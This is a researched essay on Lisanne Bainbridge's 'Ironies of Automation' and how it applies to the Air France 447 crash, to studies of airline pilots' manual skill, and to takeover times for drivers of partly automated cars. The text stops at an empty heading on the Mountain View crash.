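# Bainbridge's ironies of automation in airliner cockpits and partly automated cars

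## What did Bainbridge argue about people who take over from machines?

Lisanne Bainbridge is a British psychologist who studied how people control complex, changing industrial processes. In her best-known article, the five-page *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that when engineers automate most of an operator's job, the part that remains can be harder than before, because the operator must watch a machine that seldom fails and then take over when it does. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as nuclear power stations, with some examples from aircraft flight decks, and did not discuss cars. She ran no experiment for the article and relied on reasoning, other people's studies and her own earlier work on operators.

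Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Her leading example is that a more advanced control system may make the human operator more crucial. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, instead credit her with defining an irony as a solution that makes its own problem worse. Their wording is close to her abstract, where she wrote that automation may expand problems with the operator, but her definition doesn't require the problem to get worse. An automated plant can therefore be much safer than the manual one it replaced and still contain every irony she listed.

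### What the designer leaves behind

Bainbridge wrote that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. But she thought designers' own mistakes could be a major source of operating problems, though people who had collected figures on them were reluctant to publish them. The operator is also left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. These tasks generally include monitoring the automatic system and the takeover, when a person resumes control after something goes wrong.

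Taking over requires manual control skill, the practised ability to steer a system by hand with actions of the right size and timing. Bainbridge cited studies of process operators moving a plant from one output level to another. Experienced operators make very few adjustments and bring the output smoothly to the new level, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. Experts can work "open-loop", making the right move without waiting to see its effect, whereas beginners have to act, wait for the reading to change and then correct. Bainbridge wrote that people who stop practising lose their judgement of size and timing most. After a long spell of monitoring, a once-experienced operator may therefore perform like a beginner and set the process oscillating. It is then hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from the operator's own misjudged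 correction. Something has usually gone wrong before anyone needs to take over, so the operator needs more skill than average at a time when lack of practice has reduced it.

The weak part of this argument is the claim that experts' skills decay through disuse. Bainbridge cited no evidence for it and gave no rate of decay. Her citation supports only the difference between beginners and experts.

Operators' knowledge of the plant suffers in a similar way, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge asked readers how much they remembered of an old school subject. Operators also acquire this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing whether it works, so they mostly forget classroom theory taught without practice. She reported a worry that the automated systems of 1983 depended on the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later generations would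 have no chance to acquire those skills.

Bainbridge argued that even an operator with perfect skill and knowledge needs to know what the plant is doing now. She called this up-to-date picture working storage. It consists of predictions and decisions the operator has already worked out, including what to do next, so the operator cannot get it from a glance at the instruments. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act quickly after an alarm does not have that time and acts on very little information.

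Bainbridge based her argument about monitoring on vigilance research that N. H. Mackworth published in 1950. She took it to show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. Psychologists call the decline in detecting rare events over time the vigilance decrement. She concluded that watching for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible", which is a stronger claim than a decrement supports, since a person who misses more events still catches some. She therefore argued that an automatic alarm with a sound signal must do the monitoring, though somebody then has to notice when the alarm breaks. She also observed that making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

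Bainbridge also questioned how much a person monitoring an automatic system could check. Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, the person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the human's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

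Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She told the story to show how much skill matters to the people who have it. By her argument that skills fade without use, running the process manually also kept the operators in practice.

### Her remedies and their conditions

Bainbridge did not oppose automation. She cited Ephrath and Young's finding that control in a cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot, although people did better by hand when they had only a single loop to control. Her advice depends mostly on how fast trouble develops and whether the process can safely stop.

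Bainbridge argued that a system should shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. Other processes have to be stabilised instead, and she gave the example of an aircraft in flight. A person can handle a failure by hand if the process can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. When a failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures that unfold at speeds between these two, drilled manual responses may give operators more time, provided that they practise often on a realistic simulator and that the designers understand every category of failure.

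In Bainbridge's article, the "reliable automatic response" to a fast failure comes from the machine, because no operator could act in time. Barry Strauch, then working for the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigation agency, wrote a 2017 retrospective that reused her title, *Ironies of Automation*. In it he quotes the phrase as if it meant the quick reactions of an experienced operator.

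She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides the fault until it is beyond control. Strauch describes a case that closely fits this concern, although he uses it mainly to illustrate poor monitoring. One of the four engines on a Boeing 747SP bound for San Francisco lost power in cruise. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disconnected. The aircraft then went into a spiralling dive, but the pilots recovered and landed. Investigators faulted the captain for failing to monitor the instruments.

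Alarms have worked less well than Bainbridge might have hoped, though she did warn that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse people. When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms reached the control centre almost at once, but the operators and their supervisors mistook them for a harmless break in the flow. The operators went on misreading the alarms for over 17 hours and twice pumped oil into the ruptured line.

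Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator if that isn't possible. Because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, she wanted training for extreme situations to concentrate on general strategies rather than specific responses. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

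### Three different losses

Later writers often conflate several problems that Bainbridge kept separate. Skill fades over a long period without practice, and only practice restores it. Loss of working storage can affect even an expert who flew or drove by hand that same morning. Operators need time to rebuild it, or can avoid losing it by staying in the control loop. Automation complacency is inadequate monitoring of an automatic system, typically because the system seldom fails. A complacent operator may have all the necessary skill but be looking elsewhere.

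Bainbridge described complacency, without using the word, when she wrote that operators will not monitor a process well after it has run acceptably for a long time. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The vigilance decrement, by contrast, sets in even when a person has nothing else to do.

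Automation dependence is also different. It is reliance so habitual that the person performs poorly without the automation. It need not involve lost skill, because the person may never have had the skill. Strauch describes an airline captain who had twice failed flight examinations before passing, and who usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. Its precise flying hid his weakness. On a snowy approach to Columbus, Ohio, in 1994, the autopilot held the flight path correctly, but on that aircraft the captain had to control the speed himself, and he let it fall until the aircraft stalled.

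Strauch's closest match to the oscillation Bainbridge predicted is an accident on a cruise ship. The second mate switched off the automatic navigation system and steered by hand, making the swings worse until the ship heeled 24 degrees and 298 people were hurt. He had taken over the watch only minutes earlier and did not know that his captains had entered unsuitable settings, so he did not understand why the ship was turning. His steering could also suggest decayed skill, but Strauch offers no evidence that he had ever steered better. Investigators blamed the captains' settings, their departure from the bridge before the heading was steady, and poor training in the navigation system.

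### What Strauch found resolved and unresolved

By 2017 flying had become much safer. Strauch recalls that in 1983 two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States, whereas the latest fatal ones he could list were in 2009 and 2013. He accepts that the drop might be due to chance but thinks it is real, and credits more reliable equipment, better procedures and training, closer oversight, and systems that warn pilots of high ground, storms and other aircraft. Investigators now also understand much better how crews lose track of what mode an automatic system is in. This record would count heavily against Bainbridge under Hollnagel and Dekker's definition of an irony, but not under her own, because she never said that automated systems would have more accidents overall.

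Strauch nonetheless judges the ironies unresolved. His best evidence is that crews repeated the same error even though airlines everywhere read accident reports. In New York in 1984, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013, airline crews left their speed to an automatic throttle during the approach and did not notice in time that the speed was wrong. The San Francisco crash also shows how hard it is to attribute such an accident to one cause. The throttle had stopped controlling speed after a routine pilot action, with only a small visual cue. Boeing had not told its customers that this could happen, and the airline discouraged flying by hand. Complacency, a poor display, a gap in training and company policy are all plausible explanations.

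Strauch traces much of the problem to training. Training costs money and brings in no revenue, so companies tend to provide only what regulators require, while designers keep adding functions. The US Federal Aviation Administration found in 2013 that in many cases pilots taught themselves to use the automation while flying passengers. Strauch doubts that anyone can remove the ironies entirely as long as every system has faults and the public insists on having a human ready to take over.

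He starts from accidents, including several that he helped to investigate, and looks for Bainbridge's ironies in them. The best known is Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its crew faced several alarms at once. Because successful takeovers leave no accident report, his cases cannot show how often people fail.

### From operators to drivers

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly, according to SAE's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all the driving under set conditions. The driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, the car's warning that a person has to drive again. These levels describe what the driver is supposed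 to do. Someone who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver, according to SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

Level 2 therefore assigns people the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought impossible to sustain. It is uncertain whether her half-hour limit applies to driving, because it concerned a display on which very little happens, while a road is full of events, even if the car handles nearly all of them. Level 3 follows her advice to rely on an alarm instead. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), an earlier edition of the standard, compares the driver's role to hearing a telephone ring, which doesn't require watching the telephone. But the driver still has to rebuild working storage, and the 2018 edition has the car keep driving for only "at least several seconds" after it requests a takeover. Plant operators took a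 quarter of an hour or more, but they were preparing to run an entire plant, and a driver may need to know only the positions of a few vehicles and the shape of the road ahead. Bainbridge gave no way to calculate how long drivers need from how long operators took, so this can only be measured in takeover experiments with drivers.

Her remedies are hard to apply to private motorists, who, unlike airline pilots, have no employer to schedule simulator practice or pay for it. Strauch points out that much of what researchers assume about automation comes from studies of highly trained operators. He leaves open whether licensing tests should cover driving with the automation as well as without it. Drivers get manual practice whenever they switch the system off, so their skill may hold up better than a plant operator's, but it may never have been high enough for an emergency.

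A car can stop more easily than an aircraft, though stopping in a fast lane is hardly safe. Under the 2018 edition of the SAE standard, a Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself in some circumstances, but a Level 4 car must be able to do so in all of them. In Bainbridge's terms, only Level 4 has a dependable automatic shutdown. Below that level, her rule for failures lasting a few seconds would seem to forbid relying on the driver at all, but she limited it to failures with no prior warning. Many road hazards give warning to someone who is already watching. A pedestrian walking across several lanes is visible for a while, though the person Uber employed to supervise its test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 missed one.

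## Did lost flying skill cause the Air France 447 crash?

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents without apportioning blame. BEA found that the engines and control surfaces had worked normally throughout. The trouble began when ice made the speed readings wrong, for about a minute at most.

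### From autopilot to stall

The captain had left for a rest about eight minutes earlier, so two copilots were flying the aircraft at 35,000 feet. The one at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, and his colleague had 6,547. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the small forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the measured speeds no longer agreed, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon after. The aircraft rolled about 8 degrees to the right, and the younger copilot began flying by hand.

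An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Normally the A330's computers prevent this by limiting how far a pilot can raise the nose, but they drop that protection when they lose reliable airspeed readings. The copilot moved his sidestick left and right almost as far as it would go to level the wings, and also pulled it back. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed quickly. His colleague told him several times to go down. He lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing.

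At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning came on and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot ever mentioned it. The copilot flying the aircraft selected full thrust and kept raising the nose, and the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet before it started to fall. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) was passing 40 degrees and the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

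### How closely it matches Bainbridge's account

Bainbridge expected an operator who was out of practice to overcorrect and make the process oscillate. The Air France 447 copilot did this in roll. BEA found that a gust caused the first roll, but his own inputs caused the later ones and were large enough to sustain them. BEA also gave an explanation that does not involve lost skill. The change of control mode had altered how the aircraft responded to the stick in roll, and he needed time to adapt. A pilot with plenty of recent practice in the normal mode might have had the same difficulty.

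The pilot had the roll under control again after about 45 seconds. The climb was the more serious problem, and it was unnecessary. BEA's simulation showed that if he had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to one side, but its height and nose angle would have changed little. When he took over, he needed to make little more than small corrections in roll.

Bainbridge also wrote that someone who must act quickly after an alarm has very little information. The copilots noticed the autopilot disconnecting before they noticed the speeds. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the cockpit messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which could have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and this one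 did, but it didn't show why it had failed. This supports her account and the rival explanation of a poor display equally well, and a clearer message might have helped a crew with any level of skill.

Bainbridge's argument about practice is harder to apply, because neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the normal angle of attack is very close to the one that sets off the stall warning. They had practised for unreliable speed readings in a simulator some months earlier, but at a lower altitude and without any of the messages they saw that night. Their simulator training on stalls took place at about 10,000 feet, and they knew during the exercise that the warning was coming.

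The copilots had mostly never learned the skill they needed, whereas Bainbridge's argument is about experienced operators whose skill has faded. There is also weak evidence that skill had faded. The copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but had made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, when pilots do most of their hand-flying. An internal Air France review had found that handling was sometimes poor among long-haul pilots, who might have lost the skill, and among pilots trained from scratch, who might never have had it. But there is no record of how well this copilot once flew by hand at cruising height, so nobody can show that he had become worse at it. His case is closer to a worry Bainbridge reported, that later generations would supervise automatic systems without ever having done the job by hand.

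### Crews who survived the same failure

The BEA studied 13 earlier cases, four of them on Air France flights, in which an A330 or its sister aircraft, the A340, lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time. In one case the readings stayed wrong for three minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than the icing lasted on Air France 447.

These crews did not diagnose the problem well either. BEA found no sign that any of them followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four did not recognise the situation. The stall warning sounded in nine cases. From a wider set of crew accounts, BEA found that many pilots had thought the warning did not match what was happening. But eight of the 13 crews stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, and the other five descended deliberately after a stall warning.

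It was therefore normal for crews to misdiagnose the failure, but unusual for them to climb 3,000 feet. The confusing messages and the gap in training can't have been enough to cause the crash, because other crews faced the same failure and survived. Lack of practice can't have been enough either, unless the surviving crews had flown by hand much more than the Air France 447 crew, and BEA did not report how much they had. All three could still have made a crash more likely, but BEA could study only the thirteen flights with enough data, which are too few to show by how much.

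BEA also described a fourteenth flight, by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, for which it had no crew report. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time they pushed the nose down hard. The plane pitched violently for four minutes, but its height varied by less than 600 feet. The TAM pilots evidently made the same startled first pull as the Air France copilot, but he kept pulling when the stall warning sounded.

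### Startle, misleading cues and teamwork

The BEA attributed the copilot's excessive first pull on the stick to startle, made worse by the lack of high-altitude practice and the unfamiliar control mode. It had much more trouble explaining why he kept pulling. He may have been absorbed in controlling the roll, or half-consciously carrying out the climb above the clouds that he had wanted to make earlier.

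Another possible cause is the flight director, a pair of crossbars on the pilot's main display that show which way to steer to follow a chosen path. It did not start the climb, but it may well have encouraged the copilot to continue it, as BEA thought likely. After the airspeed readings failed, the bars vanished and reappeared several times. When they came back, they could be set to hold a climb, and a pilot following them would have kept the nose too high. But they did not indicate a climb until 2:10:26, when the aircraft was already climbing at about 6,000 feet a minute.

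A worse flaw was that the stall warning went silent in the deepest part of the stall, because the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. This could have taught him that raising the nose was the right response. It also made the situation harder for the captain to understand. But the warning began cutting out only after it had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, by which time, according to BEA, it was probably too late to recover.

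The copilots may not have reacted during those 54 seconds because another alarm had been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected, and two very brief stall warnings at the start may have seemed false. The copilot at the controls also seems to have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. He said, "I have the impression we have speed", reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. A stalling wing makes an aircraft shake, and the copilots' training had presented shaking as a sign of excessive speed as well as of a stall. On the A330, this shaking occurs only near a stall. If his training misled him, his knowledge had not decayed, because he was remembering what he had been taught.

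Better teamwork might have saved the aircraft despite his handling. The other copilot noticed the climb early and gave advice that BEA considered imprecise but sufficient for the moment. But he could not easily see his colleague's sidestick inputs, and he soon turned back to the failure and to calling the captain. Later he called out that he was taking control, but the younger copilot took it back almost at once without saying so. The captain had never clearly told the copilots who was in charge, and had implicitly chosen the less experienced one.

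The crew's poor manual control skill at high altitude is a good explanation for the first half-minute. After that, their failure to recognise the stall matters more. The evidence that they once had either skill and then lost it is weak.

### The companies' part

Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, interpret the crash as a failure of a whole system that is very safe as long as it stays within its limits. Automation keeps pilots away from the aircraft's limits, so they gain little experience of flying near them. When the automation cuts out, pilots lose its protection just when they most need that experience. Oliver and colleagues add that if airlines and manufacturers respond to each accident with tighter automatic limits, pilots may become even less able to cope when those limits fail.

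Oliver and colleagues' claim that pilots' abilities erode is close to Bainbridge's main irony, but they rely on other writers for it. They cite her for a different point, that automation may give ambiguous or inappropriate signals in unusual conditions. They worked from BEA's report and a book by an A330 pilot, which can show how the crew behaved that night but not whether they had once flown better.

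Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France captains reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed caused by ice in the probes that measure it. Airbus said pilots should follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Air France decided to fit a newer type of probe, but the first batch arrived six days before the crash, too late for this aircraft. BEA, the French accident investigator, found that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had all thought the procedure kept the risk under control, even though crews repeatedly failed to apply it. They had given pilots a task that the automation could not do, and had not checked whether pilots could do it.

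A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter in 2023, but prosecutors appealed. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum. According to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". DW did not report the detailed reasoning, so it is unclear whether the judges gave more weight to the probes or to the training. Both companies said they would appeal. The verdict does not contradict BEA's finding that a pilot's inputs caused the climb, because the companies could be legally responsible for what that pilot had never practised.

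### What tests of airline pilots show

One crash can't establish whether automation weakens flying skill in general. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director, then by hand with neither. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised without either to keep their skills sharp.

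The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. During arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot, 11 of 48 by hand with the flight director and 7 of 48 by hand without it. The differences were not statistically significant, and neither recent practice nor the level of automation predicted errors in that phase. The pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with 2 of 32 in the other.

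The pilots did worse when they had to think without the automation's help. Casner and colleagues saw more frequent and more serious problems in navigation and failure recognition combined than in hand-flying. They had the pilots navigate without the flight management computer, something none of the pilots practised. The pilots missed their assigned height by more than 300 feet on 5 of 32 occasions, and the average miss was 4,686 feet. The researchers also switched off the system that announces instrument failures and then introduced three failures, including a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong.

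The researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about roughly every two minutes. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and about 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Their performance on the thinking tasks was associated with how much their minds wandered when the automation was on. Casner and colleagues therefore suggest that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they follow closely what the automation is doing.

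These results support Bainbridge's claim that people most easily recall the knowledge they use often. But she also thought that people who stop practising lose their judgement of the size and timing of actions most, and in this study that kind of skill lasted better. The results are also consistent with Air France 447, where the crew's worst failure was one of recognition. However, 16 pilots are too few to rule out a moderate loss of hand-flying skill, and nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier. The pilots also knew they were in an experiment, so the study provides little evidence about a sudden takeover at night.

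Other researchers have found more trouble with hand-flying. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an instrument approach to a runway by hand, without a flight director. They concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skill, and recommended extra training or more frequent short-haul flying for long-haul crews. Their sample was much larger than Casner's, but they compared groups of pilots and did not measure whether any individual's skill declined over time.

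In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot licence. This is somewhat better evidence of decay, because pilots must meet that standard to get the licence. The result conflicts with Casner's finding that hand-flying skill stays mostly intact. The two studies used different tasks and scoring, which may explain much of the disagreement.

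The most recent evidence comes from ordinary flights. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an analysis at one large airline found that 30% of pilots used the rudder excessively and in repeated cycles after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This looks much like the oscillation Bainbridge predicted, and the pilots had presumably chosen to take over. But the figure may not apply to other airlines, and it doesn't show whether the same pilots used to fly more smoothly.

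### Practice and the safety record

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. Its alert, which Oliver and colleagues quote, advised airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand when the workload is low. BEA had already recommended that the European regulator require regular exercises in handling an approaching stall and in stall recovery, including at high altitude. BEA's proposal is closer to what the Air France crew lacked, because hand-flying on a quiet approach maintains general handling skills but gives no experience of thin air or of a stall.

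Allowing pilots to practise flying by hand may not be enough. Halldale reports that pilots avoid it because they are afraid of triggering alerts in the systems airlines use to monitor flight data. An airline's monitoring can thus discourage the manual flying that its policy encourages.

The main reply to this worry is that automation has made flying much safer. Oliver and colleagues credit modern automated cockpits with a significant part of the fall in accidents, but note that loss-of-control accidents, the category that includes Air France 447, had not declined along with most other kinds. They cite an airline industry count of 37 fatal loss-of-control accidents from 2010 to 2014, which caused 1,242 deaths, or 43% of all airline deaths in that period. That percentage would rise as other accidents became rarer, even if loss of control became no more common. The lack of decline is stronger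 evidence of faded skill, though pilots lose control for many other reasons too. These figures are no reason to take automation out of the cockpit, and neither the regulators nor Oliver and colleagues propose that. Both want pilots to practice flying without it more often.

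## Can a driver take back control of a partly automated car in time?

A driver's chance of taking back control in time depends heavily on whether the car gives a warning. A Level 3 car must detect that it is approaching its limits and issue a takeover request, but the driver of a Level 2 car must notice problems unaided, such as the car failing to brake. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of Level 2 malfunctions, cautions that drivers cannot count on a Level 2 car to warn them early enough.

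Steve Casner, who had also tested the Boeing 747 pilots, wrote *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (2016) with Ed Hutchins and Norman. They thought partly automated cars posed a harder problem than cockpits, because drivers have little training and may have only seconds to react, while pilots usually have minutes. Extra time does not guarantee a good takeover, as Air France 447 shows. Takeover experiments most often give drivers between three and seven seconds.

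### From the warning to steady control

During a takeover, the driver has to notice the warning or hazard, look at the road, understand the situation, decide what to do, act, and then steady the car. These steps overlap, and researchers differ on which one marks the end of the takeover time.

Some researchers stop timing the takeover when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and rejected that measure. The time people take to get their hands and feet ready hardly varies between situations, probably because the movement is mostly reflex. Liang and colleagues instead measure up to the first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. But a driver can do either and still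 be wrong about what is happening, as the Air France copilot was when he first pulled back on the stick.

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured how long drivers take to steady their steering after the automation switches off. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a motion simulator, on a motorway with a target speed of 70 mph. In one drive the automation switched off every six minutes. In another it switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road ahead for ten seconds or more. In both drives, drivers made few steering corrections for about ten seconds, then a burst of them. Their steering settled only after about 35 to 40 seconds, by which time a car at 70 mph has travelled more than a kilometre.

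Merat and colleagues interpret the first ten seconds, when drivers made few steering corrections, as the time they needed to resume control. The road had only gentle curves, so perhaps there was little to correct at first. But the car's position in the lane then began to vary much more, which suggests the drivers had let it drift.

Lost skill is an unlikely cause of the burst of corrections, even though it resembles the swings that Bainbridge expected from operators who were out of practice. The drivers averaged 27,000 miles a year, and in the timed drive the car had been steering itself for only six minutes. They had more likely lost their working storage. They may also have lost their feel for the steering. When people steer, their eyes guide their hands, and *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes how automatic steering breaks that link.

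### How much warning is enough?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from the takeover request, or the start of the hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

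The slowest result came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it mostly shows that people take over more slowly when they aren't rushed. In comparisons within single experiments, drivers with a longer time budget also took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Drivers who took over slowly may therefore have been able to do it faster, so researchers can't infer people's limits directly from these times.

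Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time. People were also a second slower at their first takeover than at their second, so experiments that repeat the exercise will underestimate how long drivers take in their first real emergency, which may come years after they buy the car. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to requests with a sound or a vibration than to purely visual ones, though only a handful of studies compared them.

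Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang, later warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) against relying on the averages. They noted that individual drivers could be much slower and that collisions come from these outliers. They also stressed that the analysis had measured how quickly people took over, but not how well.

Drivers also need time after their first input. Using studies that recommended a time budget, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 2.65 seconds to the first input and another 6 seconds to deal with the situation. The recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, but in eight of the 11 studies they list, the recommendation was at least as long as the longest budget the researchers had tested. Some of these recommendations may therefore reflect the design of the experiment more than what drivers need.

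Drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it, so more warning isn't always better. Liang and colleagues want the car to predict how long a particular driver will need and then add a margin. They expect results to improve and then slowly worsen as drivers get more time, but have not yet quantified this effect.

At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres a second, so a ten-second time budget gives the driver 361 metres before the obstacle. Suppose the car holds that speed until the driver brakes. A driver who responds after the average 2.72 seconds has used 98 metres and has 263 left. Braking firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, takes 109 metres, so the car stops 154 metres short of the obstacle. A driver who needs eight seconds has only 72 metres left and, braking just as hard, hits the obstacle at about 75 km/h.

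If steering takes 35 seconds to settle, a driver who swerves round the obstacle will be about 900 metres past it before the car is steady again. Ten seconds is probably enough for most people to brake in a straight line, but it is much less certain that they could change lanes safely among other cars in that time.

### What simulators can and cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Simulators are good for comparing conditions because researchers can safely stage the same near-crash many times. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), for instance, found in *When Context Dominates* that the type of hazard affected takeovers more than a second task did. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for a moving pedestrian than for a crash blocking the road. The second tasks were conversation and a memory exercise, so the result doesn't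 conflict with the finding that holding a phone delays takeovers.

Simulators are a weaker guide to how people behave on a real road. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, gives several reasons. A simulator may lack the visual cues that show whether an object ahead is moving, and the physical forces that guide steering and braking. People also know they can't get hurt, so they may take more risks. Because researchers can stage the most dangerous situations only in a simulator, the published results may make automation's effects look worse than they are.

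Takeovers in real cars seem to be faster. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds. But if those drivers were the manufacturers' test staff, who are paid to watch the road, their speed is weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary owner reading a message would take over.

Pipkorn ran experiments on a test track and on public roads, using cars that only appeared to drive themselves. All the participants who experienced Level 3 driving responded to the takeover requests, and afterwards they generally drove about as well as in manual driving. But for up to 15 seconds after the request, they looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers do, so some of them had started driving again before they were watching the road as much as manual drivers do.

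### Drivers who looked and still crashed

The most troubling evidence about Level 2 comes from three test-track experiments in which Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all at Volvo Cars, tested 106 drivers (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). For 30 minutes, the drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the test car did nothing to avoid.

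Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. However, some of those who crashed may not have been holding the wheel. Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, appear to have analysed the same 76 drivers, some of whom were not instructed to hold it.

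Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to act. The vigilance decrement therefore can't explain these crashes. Automation complacency is a better explanation, although these drivers were not looking elsewhere. After the car had driven well for half an hour, they apparently expected it to deal with the object too.

If drivers pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails, a car that makes frequent mistakes might keep its driver more alert. People had to step in every 9 minutes when the American Automobile Association tested several driver assistance systems in Los Angeles traffic (Renesis, 2025, *Humans had to intervene every 9 minutes in the AAA's test*). Those systems failed far more often than the kind of machine Bainbridge had in mind. The danger she described may grow as they improve, at least until they need no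 supervision.

The drivers who crashed were doing much of what a Level 2 car requires of its driver. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues more broadly that supervising a car for long periods itself damages the driver's ability to take over, and that anyone judging a driver should consider this.

Drivers did much better when the car warned them. Pipkorn found that none crashed when a car with Level 3 automation issued a takeover request before they met the same kind of obstacle. The request made it clear that driving was now their job. This is good evidence for Bainbridge's view that an alarm should do the monitoring, but a Level 3 car that fails to detect an obstacle will not request a takeover, and its driver may legitimately be watching a film.

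### The Mountain View crash

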